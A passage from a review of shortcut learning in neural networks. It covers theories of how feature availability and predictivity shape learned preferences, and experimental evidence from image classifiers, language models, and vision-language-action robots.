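Hermann and colleagues (preprint 2023, ICLR 2024) explain such cases by distinguishing a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature from the input and use it. They built artificial data in which they could vary each property independently.

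Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on μ for one label and −μ for the other. A feature's predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label:

ρ = P(y = sign(z))

A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.9, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. The network does not receive the two numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 numbers, x, that mixes them:

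x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and α_s and α_c are the amplifications of the shortcut and core features. If α_s is 64 times α_c, a change in the shortcut feature moves the input 64 times as far as an equal change in the core feature. The other way to alter availability is nesting, which passes a feature through one or more layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The input still contains the feature's information, but a model has to undo the random network's transformation to use it.

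After training, they tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and compared its answers ŷ with the sign of each feature:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of combinations. With the answers coded as 0 and 1, reliance is 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut feature, −1 for one that uses only the core feature, and 0 for one that uses them equally.

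Some reliance on the shortcut feature is usually right, since two imperfect cues are better than one. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of the optimal classifier, which for these data is a standard statistical method called linear discriminant analysis:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

For example, if the predictivities are 0.85 and 0.9 and the features have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network that used both features equally would have a bias of 0.67. A positive bias, such as the 0.53 of one network they illustrate, therefore means that a network uses the shortcut feature too much, not necessarily that it uses it more than the core feature. (Li, Gai and Zhang use the same name for a different quantity,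 which compares a model with the true labels instead of with an optimal classifier.)

The main experiments used 3,200 training examples and a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9. When the shortcut feature was equally predictive, networks preferred whichever feature was more available. When the shortcut feature was available enough, networks preferred it even though it was less predictive than the core feature.

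Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased when the amplification ratio was 64 and the predictivities were 0.85 for the shortcut feature and 0.9 for the core feature. In a network with two hidden layers, with both predictivities at 0.9 and a ratio of 32, nonlinear units produced more bias than linear ones. The nonlinear units they tested were ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and tanh, which compresses values along an S-shaped curve. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to cause a bias.

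The result for linear units is expected. These networks were trained on squared error, and amplifying a feature doesn't change the best linear fit, because a feature 64 times larger needs a weight 64 times smaller. Linear discriminant analysis is also linear, so a fully trained linear network should learn almost the same rule.

To test the idea on images, they drew a circle and a square at random places on a canvas and let z_s set the colour of the circle and z_c the colour of the square. The circle covered between one and five times as many pixels as the square. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network favoured the circle even when its colour was less predictive than the square's.

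This may be why networks so often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the animal does. In photographs of birds, Hermann and colleagues found that networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, when parts of the background were missing, or when the background was grey. Enlarging the bird also makes it easier to see, but the other two changes affect only the background.

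### The kernel argument

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on the neural tangent kernel, which measures how training a network on one example affects its answers on others. In an extremely wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can use it to predict what the network will learn.

They ask how much the learned function would change if one feature became slightly more available. A network with linear units is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their availability. A ReLU network is more sensitive to the shortcut feature when

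a_s μ_s > a_c μ_c

where a is a feature's availability (its amplification) and μ reflects its predictivity. Equally predictive features have the same μ, so the more available one always has more influence. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the shortcut feature has more influence once its amplification is about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

The theorem gives the direction of the bias but not its size. The two sensitivities first differ in the ninth derivative, so a small change in availability would have an extremely small effect. The proof also replaces the true ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes that examples of each class lie very close to their average. This last assumption is awkward because, with so little scatter, both features would predict the label almost perfectly. Lim and colleagues object that real examples are widely scattered. The experiments are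 therefore stronger evidence for the role of availability than the theorem is.

### Simplicity, starvation and margins

Earlier researchers had noticed that networks sometimes prefer the less predictive feature. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, attributed this to simplicity bias. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary between the classes needs to make the best use of it. In the simplest case, one cut separates the classes. If the classes alternate in seven bands along a line, separating them takes six cuts.

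In one experiment, a simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while many seven-band features predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on new examples. Scrambling the simple feature reduced their accuracy to chance, so they had not used the others. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the seven-band features and scored 100%, so they were capable of using them. The experiment parallels the example of the cow whose shape is right 95% of the time. The preference for an easy feature reduced even i.i.d. accuracy.

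Shah and colleagues also placed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. Shah and colleagues proved that training a network with one hidden layer quickly puts nearly all the weight on a feature that separates the classes with one cut. The weight on an equally predictive feature that separates them into three bands stays close to its random starting value.

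Gradient starvation is one proposed mechanism for simplicity bias. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where it described how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) developed the idea into a more general theory in *Gradient Starvation*.

A network's preference for some features over others depends on how cross-entropy loss weights training examples. For each example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct label's logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that label. For a photograph of a cow, this is 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. If a network first learns to recognize cows by the grass and becomes confident about cows on grass, those photographs almost stop influencing the weights, and the network gets little further training on the cow's shape.

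Pezeshki and colleagues define the strength of a feature through the kernel and write z₂* for the trained network's response to the weaker of two features. Starvation occurs when

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

so that increasing the strength s₁ of the stronger feature reduces the response to the weaker one. They prove this for two slightly overlapping features in a very wide network. In an illustration with points on a plane, moving two groups of points slightly apart let a straight line separate them, and the network then ignored the vertical axis, which it had used before. Longer training and several common remedies for overfitting did not bring it back. Hermann and colleagues point out that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability, so it cannot show which of the two caused the preference.

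In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that training with cross-entropy can lead even a linear model to rely on a shortcut. They used 1,000 training examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another matched it only 90% of the time but was 10 times larger, and the other 298 were noise. The model classified every training example correctly but got less than 40% right on a test in which the large input matched the label only 10% of the time.

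They explain this through the margin, which is the model's output multiplied by the label and is positive for correct answers. If a linear model can separate the training data perfectly, long training with cross-entropy moves it towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A weight of 0.1 on the large input has as much effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect one. The model therefore uses the large input for most examples and fits the exceptions using chance patterns in the noise, which do not recur in new data.

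This is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are unbiased, because they trained theirs on squared error. In Puli and colleagues' data, only weights that use the perfect input alone have zero squared error on the training examples. Cross-entropy can therefore cause a shortcut that squared error would avoid. It can't be the only cause, though, because Hermann and colleagues' nonlinear networks were also trained on squared error and were still biased.

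### Large groups and slow learning

Lim and colleagues (2026) add another cause, the number of examples that share the shortcut feature. In a linear network, clusters with more examples have patterns (eigenfunctions of the kernel) with larger eigenvalues, provided the clusters' average inputs are similar in magnitude. The network learns these patterns faster. The remaining error on a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate, λ the eigenvalue and t the training time. If one pattern has an eigenvalue 10 times that of another, its error has fallen by 65% when the other's has fallen by 10%.

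The advantage can also remain after training. When the cluster averages μ_k are at right angles to one another, the size of the weight on the pattern for cluster k is

|w_k| = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose one cluster has 90% of the examples and another 10%, and both averages have length 1. If V is 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, a ratio of about 5 to 1. If V is 0.01, they are 0.99 and 0.91. Group size therefore matters much more when the examples are scattered, which is why Lim and colleagues objected to assuming that they are not.

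They also proved that strongly penalising large outputs, a way of controlling margins, makes a linear network trained with cross-entropy converge to the same boundary as one trained with squared error. In their data, that boundary still favours the larger clusters. But because it is also the best linear fit, the network would have no shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' sense when compared with the best linear classifier. A network can rely heavily on a shortcut without using it more than the training data justify, as in the cow example, where shape is right only 85% of the time.

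*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, by LaBonte and Muthukumar, instead analyzes how a nonlinear network trains. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ (exclusive-or, or XOR). Neither of these inputs alone gives any information about the label. A third input matches the label except in a small share λ of examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

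At first, the weights for the shortcut and for XOR both grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start because a single input predicts the label. Once the network is confident about most examples, those examples contribute little to the gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing. This is essentially the mechanism that Pezeshki and colleagues described. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the others, even with about enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

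The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated larger shares with 100 inputs, some units learned XOR about 500 steps into training, while others kept the shortcut. In a simplified model of a single unit, the XOR weight grows at the rate

R = 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has settled. This is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. A network may therefore appear to ignore the intended feature because training ended too soon.

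Li, Gai and Zhang seem to reach the opposite conclusion about stochastic gradient descent. They argue that computing each step from a small random batch favours the core feature, whereas using all the data favours the shortcut. Their proof assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, networks learned colour before shape, smaller batches reduced the bias, and random noise in the images increased it. Their result may be compatible with LaBonte and Muthukumar's, whose proof uses batches so large that chance differences between them hardly matter.

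The theorems rest on different assumptions, and most of them cover only a very simple network:

| Source | Network | Loss | Main assumptions about the data or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | One hidden ReLU layer, with fixed output weights | Hinge, which is zero for large enough margins | A one-cut and a three-band feature, both perfect, plus noise |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Extremely wide | Cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights | Two labels; two slightly overlapping features of unequal strength |
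| Puli and colleagues | Linear | Cross-entropy | A perfect core feature, a large shortcut feature, few exceptions and many noise inputs |
| Hermann and colleagues | Two layers, extremely wide | Squared error | Very little scatter; an approximate ReLU kernel |
| Lim and colleagues | Linear; extremely wide for the result on speed | Squared error | Bell-shaped clusters, most of them sharing the shortcut |
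| LaBonte and Muthukumar | One hidden ReLU layer, with trained output weights | Cross-entropy | A vanishing share of exceptions; large batches of new examples |
| Li, Gai and Zhang | Several ReLU layers | Squared error | One core and one shortcut feature, each with its own part of the network |

In most of these accounts, a feature gains an advantage when it is easy to extract and matches most labels. They differ on whether the loss, the nonlinear units or the data is the main reason that advantage becomes a lasting preference. There may be no single main reason, since changing any one of the three can create or remove a shortcut.

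### The amount of data

More data from the same source leaves the correlations as they were, but it can still change which feature a network chooses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. The cost of a rule p, apart from a constant, is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule is expensive to describe, but that cost is fixed, while the cost of poor predictions grows with every example.

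In the cow and camel example, if the background rule is right 90% of the time, encoding the labels with it takes about 0.47 bits per label. If the animal rule is right 95% of the time, it takes about 0.29. Suppose describing the animal rule takes 1,000 more bits than describing the background rule (an invented figure). The animal rule then gives the shorter total description once there are more than about 5,500 photographs. If it were right only 85% of the time, its total description would be longer for any number of photographs.

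More data can also have the opposite effect, because with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn complicated shortcuts, such as a long list of watermarks that identify where each image came from. Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks switched features in the order the theory predicted.

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) reports experiments that partly support this account. Each feature was a string of bits, and the label depended on whether a hidden selection of about half the bits contained an odd number of 1s. Longer strings are harder to learn, so Paren used length to set availability and added wrong labels to set predictivity. In one test, an 8-bit feature with a predictivity of 0.85 competed with another feature of 6 to 12 bits. With at least 80,000 examples, both kinds of network in the study learned to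 use the better feature in every case.

A harder test combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with one perfect feature. If the weak features make errors independently, a majority vote among them is right 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the networks still had trouble using the perfect feature once it was 10 or more bits long, unless the weak features were only 2 bits long. Unlimited new examples helped the simpler networks, multilayer perceptrons, but often made Transformers worse. Paren attributes this to slower training on varied data. The compression account leaves out training speed because it assumes that the learner finds the rule that compresses the data best.

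Transformers handled wrong labels better than perceptrons did, but handled long features worse. These differences may not be due to architecture alone, because the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as perceptrons of the same width setting and were trained with a different learning rate and extra protection against overfitting.

### Why availability has no agreed measure

Researchers can set a feature's availability in artificial data by choosing an amplification or a number of bits, but nobody knows the corresponding number for a cow in a photograph. Morwani, Batra and colleagues note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier studies relied on partly artificial images because the field had no general, rigorous definition even of a feature.

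Paren lists several rival measures of simplicity, including the number of straight pieces in a boundary, the number of parameters a model needs to learn the feature, and how well a linear method can read the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects most of them to agree in practice because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function. This is doubtful for the circles and squares, because making the circle four times as large changed what the network relied on without requiring a more or less complicated boundary between its colours. Size and complexity therefore seem to be separate sources of availability.

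A single formula can also hide the difference between availability and predictivity. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition under which a linear model in training favours the shortcut feature:

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and core features and α is the share of examples in which the shortcut feature matches the label. If α is 0.9, the shortcut feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong. The paper itself notes that the condition conflates feature strength with imbalance in the data.

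Other measures look inside a network. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) measures how easily a network extracts a feature across its layers, and finds that simple features such as colour are readable throughout. Lim and colleagues propose a measure based on the kernel K:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

where g lists the labels that a feature alone would assign to the examples. A is large when those labels match the patterns the network learns fastest. It increased as they enlarged a patch in the corner of handwritten digits, and in two collections of photographs it was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones.

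The evidence from photographs is partly circular, because Lim and colleagues chose the shortcut labels by examining what their networks predicted. A measure of availability can explain a preference only if it identifies the preferred feature before anyone sees the network's predictions. Lim and colleagues also report that the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present.

A feature's availability may also depend on how the network is trained. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) describes how ordinary gradient descent in a simple linear network learns patterns one after another, strongest first, while an idealised version of the newer Muon training method learns them all at the same speed. Whether examples are repeated can also matter. With the same number of training steps, Paren's Transformer learned a 16-bit feature from 8,000 examples that it saw repeatedly, but failed to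 learn a 12-bit feature when every example was new.

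## Evidence from image recognition, text and robot control

Researchers know every feature in artificial data and how well it predicts the label, but with photographs, sentences and robots they have to infer what a model relies on from how its output changes with the input. Some of the best-known experiments do this more convincingly than others.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows. A commercial labelling service recognised the cow in an alpine pasture with a confidence of 0.99. Its top five labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also taken at the seaside, the most specific animal label it gave was "mammal".

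To measure the problem, they used camera traps, which take pictures when something warm or moving passes. Each trap stays in one place, so all its pictures have nearly the same background. They trained a network to recognise 15 kinds of animal on 13,553 images from 10 locations in the American Southwest. They then tested it on pictures taken at the same locations on other days, and on pictures from nine new locations.

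Beery and colleagues' network misclassified 19.06% of the animal pictures from familiar locations and 41.04% of those from new ones. When they cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. Errors were still 2.4 times as common at new locations, compared with 2.2 times for the full pictures. Reliance on backgrounds is therefore probably not the whole explanation for the gap, since cropping should then have narrowed this ratio.

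The boxes still contained a little background, and the locations differed in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle. Each location had its own mix of species, so the background offered a shortcut opportunity. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of a shortcut from the other reasons why unfamiliar locations are harder.

In a follow-up, *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) attributed failures in new regions to changed backgrounds and to species missing from the training data. They proposed finding the animals with a general detector, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region. Researchers still use the 2018 photographs to test models, for example in *WildIng* (2026).

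### Waterbirds

To isolate the effect of the background, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenery for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In the training set of 4,795 pictures, they put 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, on an ocean or a lake and the other 5% in a forest. They reversed the proportions for landbirds. Only 56 of the training pictures show waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on water and half on land.

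A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average weights each combination by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting every one of them wrong would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

The network had classified every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one pass through the data instead of 300, the worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. This suggests that the network learned the background first and more about the birds later, which fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's account that the intended feature can emerge late in training.

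A worst-group score on Waterbirds reflects the training procedure as well as the data. For example, the score was 21.3% with a strong penalty on large weights.

Waterbirds gives much clearer evidence of reliance on the background than the camera traps do, but it is less realistic. Its pictures are collages with only four types of scenery, which probably makes the background easier to classify than in ordinary photographs. *AIM* (2025) describes a harder version, now also in common use, in which every training picture has the expected background.

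### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a shortcut that nobody had introduced on purpose. They examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a competition dataset of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both recognised horses well.

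For some horse pictures, a heatmap of the Fisher vector classifier's decision highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The organisers had collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright mark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for many years.

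Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from horse pictures, which greatly weakened the classifier's decision that they showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap alone because only the tag had changed. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later confirmed the effect with a different explanation method, which highlighted both the tag and the horse's rider.

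Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the classifier had "overfitted" the collection, but ordinary overfitting would have lowered its accuracy on the test photographs. The classifier could not have relied on the tag alone, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For other pictures it used the horse and rider, or the wooden hurdles found at riding events.

Removing the tag barely changed the deep network's output. The network had learned a different shortcut from the same collection, and this one came from how the researchers prepared the images. The network needed square inputs, so the software filled in the borders of the photographs. In aeroplane pictures this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the method of filling strongly affected its output.

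### Texture against shape

The picture of a cat with elephant skin comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They made 1,280 such pictures from 16 categories, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. Four networks classified the same pictures.

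When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure for ResNet-50 was 22.1%, and the other three networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. These percentages leave out answers that matched neither, which were common because many of the pictures were hard to recognise.

Geirhos and colleagues then replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified images by shape 81% of the time. The reliance on texture therefore depended on the training data and was not fixed by the architecture.

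They also tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels. On ordinary ImageNet, the correct label was among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time. When they trained and tested it on the restyled pictures, the figure was 10.0%. Small local patterns are thus enough to classify much of ImageNet, which is good evidence of a shortcut opportunity, whether or not larger networks use it.

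Ease of learning may not explain why networks tend to classify pictures by texture rather than shape. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks learned to classify ambiguous pictures by shape at least as easily as by texture. Adding colour distortion, noise and blur to the training pictures made networks rely less on texture, while random cropping made them rely on it more. However, *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) cites earlier work for the claim that textures are simpler for networks to learn.

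In 2025, Burgert and colleagues added a more basic objection to the conflict test. A network may follow the more noticeable cue when two cues conflict, yet depend on the other one in normal pictures. Their own test removed one cue at a time, and its results also depended on how the network was trained. After they shuffled small pieces of each picture, the standard ResNet-50 kept 28% of its accuracy, while the same architecture trained with a modern recipe kept 62%.

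CLIP, a network that learns to match images with their captions, performed most like people. It kept 76% of its accuracy in the shuffling test, the same as people, and 95% when texture was smoothed away, compared with 98% for people. Newer designs did not always do better, and one version of EfficientNet kept only 24% after shuffling.

It is uncertain how much a network's preference for shape or texture matters in practice. Training on both restyled and ordinary pictures raised one object-detection score from 70.7 to 75.1, which Geirhos and colleagues saw as a benefit of using shape. But Burgert and colleagues cite later studies in which restyled pictures made networks more robust regardless of any preference for shape, and in which neither preference reliably predicted how well a network generalised.

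### Models trained without labels

CLIP resembled people in these tests, but the tests did not cover cues such as writing in the picture, so they do not show that CLIP avoids shortcuts. Kauffmann and colleagues examined a version of CLIP and two other models trained without category labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph.

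Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. Of the three models they examined, CLIP matched two pictures of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner, while the other two used the truck. In photographs of fish, all three responded to the people and not to the fish. To measure the consequences, the researchers trained simple classifiers on each model's features to distinguish 8 kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish.

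| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every picture | Fish, original | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

Only CLIP lost much accuracy when every truck had a logo. Removing the internal features that responded most to text brought its accuracy back to 85.0%, which is strong evidence that the text in the logos caused the drop. The fish results are harder to interpret because the network trained with labels also lost 2 points on the pictures with people.

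Kauffmann and colleagues trace these shortcuts mainly to the training tasks. Text in a picture often helps CLIP find the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match cropped copies of the same photograph, and a person in the middle of the photograph is enough to match them. Like the lens fringes that Doersch and colleagues found in 2015, these cues help with the training task but not with recognising objects.

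They call their findings the first evidence of Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such effects in programs that look for unusual images. Every model in that study relied on irrelevant features in at least some cases.

### Patterns too faint to see

A shortcut can also consist of differences that nobody would notice. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a factory inspection program that adds up the squared differences between a new picture and stored pictures of undamaged products. Each picture consists of 150,528 numbers between −1 and 1, with three colour values for each of its 224 × 224 pixels.

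Suppose noise changes every number by 0.02 (an invented figure), which would be practically invisible. The squared differences add up to 150,528 × 0.02², or about 60. A scratch that changes the numbers in 1% of the picture by 0.2 also adds about 60, so the noise counts as much as the scratch. If the program added up plain differences instead, the noise would count ten times as much as the scratch. With fourth powers, it would count a hundredth as much.

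The experiments gave the same ranking. Kauffmann and colleagues measured performance with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed defects and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. When they resized the pictures with a method that smooths out fine detail, the score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with plain differences, from 0.92 to 0.80 with squares, and from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers.

PatchCore, a more advanced detector built on a pretrained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the images beforehand nearly eliminated the drop for both PatchCore and the version with squares, which confirms that fine detail caused the drop.

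A network can learn a category from faint patterns alone, as Ilyas and colleagues showed when they trained a new network on pictures with almost invisible changes.

### The word "not"

Sagawa and colleagues also tested whether BERT, a language model from 2018, could tell if the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The people who wrote the pairs often used words such as "never" and "nothing" in contradictions. BERT scored 82.5% on average, but only 65.7% on its worst group when the pairs were divided by correct answer and by whether they contained such a word.

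In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a harder task, in which a program receives a claim and a reason and has to choose which of two statements, called warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, three points below that of untrained people.

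Niven and Kao found that the most useful single word was "not". In 64% of the examples, only one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. A program that chose the warrant with "not" and otherwise guessed would score about 57% on the whole collection, but only about 51% on the test examples, because "not" was a much weaker cue there. BERT must therefore have used other cues, and they mention several, including "is", "do" and "are".

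BERT still reached 71% when it received only the two warrants, without the claim or the reason. Adding the reason raised its best score by 4 points and adding the claim raised it by 2, so Niven and Kao concluded that such cues accounted for all of the 77%.

This sum is not very convincing because it uses the best of 20 training runs. The median was 67.5% with the warrants alone but 57.4% with the reason added.

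Their other experiment provides stronger evidence. They paired each argument with a copy in which the claim was negated, so that the other warrant became the correct one. Every word then appeared equally often in correct and incorrect warrants. BERT, still trained on the original arguments, scored at most 53% on this set, with a median of about 50%.

The paper that introduced the task, *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), contained an early sign of the problem. Its networks did no better than guessing when trained on similarly mirrored examples. The paper presented this as evidence that nobody could solve the task just by looking at words, but more likely, mirroring had removed the cues the networks were using.

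### Questions that need two steps

Jiang and Bansal studied HotpotQA, a collection of questions meant to require facts from two documents. One question asks what an international football federation voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. A reader is supposed to identify the father as Peter Schmeichel, then look up the award. But only one of the documents mentions such a vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", by matching words from the question without identifying the father.

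They checked 50 questions of this type and found such a shortcut in 26. They then added documents about other subjects with similar wording and false answers, such as "World's Best Defender". A standard model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.32% to 26.67%. Because a model could have learned a new shortcut, ignoring titles that appeared only once, they also added a genuine document for each false document's title.

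The frequency of this shortcut depends on the collection and the counting method. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (2023) used an automatic measure of word overlap and found the shortcut in 151 of 715 questions from a smaller version of HotpotQA, but in only 56 of 5,791 from another collection, 2Wiki.

### Large language models

Large language models usually answer multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, without training on the dataset the questions come from, so they have less opportunity to learn its peculiarities. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that the models tended to ignore misleading word matches. But when the documents contained a complete false chain of reasoning, the models' scores fell by up to 45% of their original value.

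In one test, Bhuiya and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the top-ranked model, who had remade a 1983 driving game by Bally Midway. It answered correctly until they added paragraphs about a 1983 Atari game and its remake, when it named the person who had remade the Atari game. People had no difficulty with such questions. The model had missed a detail, but this isn't clear evidence of shortcut learning, because the experiment did not identify a correlation in training that would have taught the model to miss it.

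The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes evidence from models' internal activity. When a model works through two steps, this activity represents the intermediate fact, such as the name of Schmeichel's father. The representation is missing on questions that the model can answer by a shortcut.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) comes closer to the controlled experiments on images. It trained a language model by trial and error on factual questions, where a search tool helps, and on maths problems, where the model could run Python code. Some of the factual questions also contained an irrelevant tag that resembled a web index number. When the same tag later appeared in maths problems, the model's rate of searching rose by 39.2 points on one set of problems and 19.9 on another, although searching was unnecessary.

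The reverse experiment put cues related to code into the maths problems, with the same imbalance in the training data. These cues changed the model's use of Python by less than 1 point on one set of factual questions and by at most 3.8 points on another. During training, the model had steadily improved at the factual questions but hardly at all at maths. A likely explanation is that the model learned to associate a cue with a tool only where it was learning to use that tool successfully.

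### Robots that follow the wrong cue

*When Listening Becomes Easier*, by Jasper Gerigk and colleagues at the University of Toronto, tests robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In training, each of two tasks always appeared with its own visual cue. The crossed test pairs the instruction for one task with the cue for the other, and the shortcut rate is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue.

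In one simulation, the robot had to pick up a bowl, and the cue was the camera angle. In another, it had to place a cube on the left or the right, and the cue was the colour of the background. A real robot had to put a cup on one of two targets, and the cue was the colour of the cup, either alone or together with a blue towel in the background.

| Task and cue | Model | Success, familiar pairs | Success, crossed pairs | Shortcut rate |
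|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl, camera angle | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% |
| Bowl, camera angle | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% |
| Cube, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% |
| Cube, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| Real cup, colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| Real cup, colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Real cup, colour and towel | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| Real cup, colour and towel | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

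In both simulations, π0 followed the cue almost every time and effectively ignored the instruction. Choosing between the two tasks at random would give a shortcut rate of about 50%, so rates near 100% are clear evidence that π0 relied on the cue.

SmolVLA was trained on the same data and never attempted the wrong task in the simulations, but it still failed in at least 90% of the crossed trials. A test that measured only success would have made the two models look almost equally bad. The camera-trap results are similarly hard to interpret because poor performance in new places could have several causes. The shortcut rate helps because it shows which mistake the robot made.

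The pretrained vision-language model that a robot model builds on also affected how often it took the shortcut. SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 differ only in this model, but on the real robot with the towel, the shortcut rate was 27.5% for SmolVLA and 100% for SmolVLA-V1. Of the vision-language models compared, Qwen2.5-VL had the best average on general benchmarks, but the robot model built on it still had a high shortcut rate.

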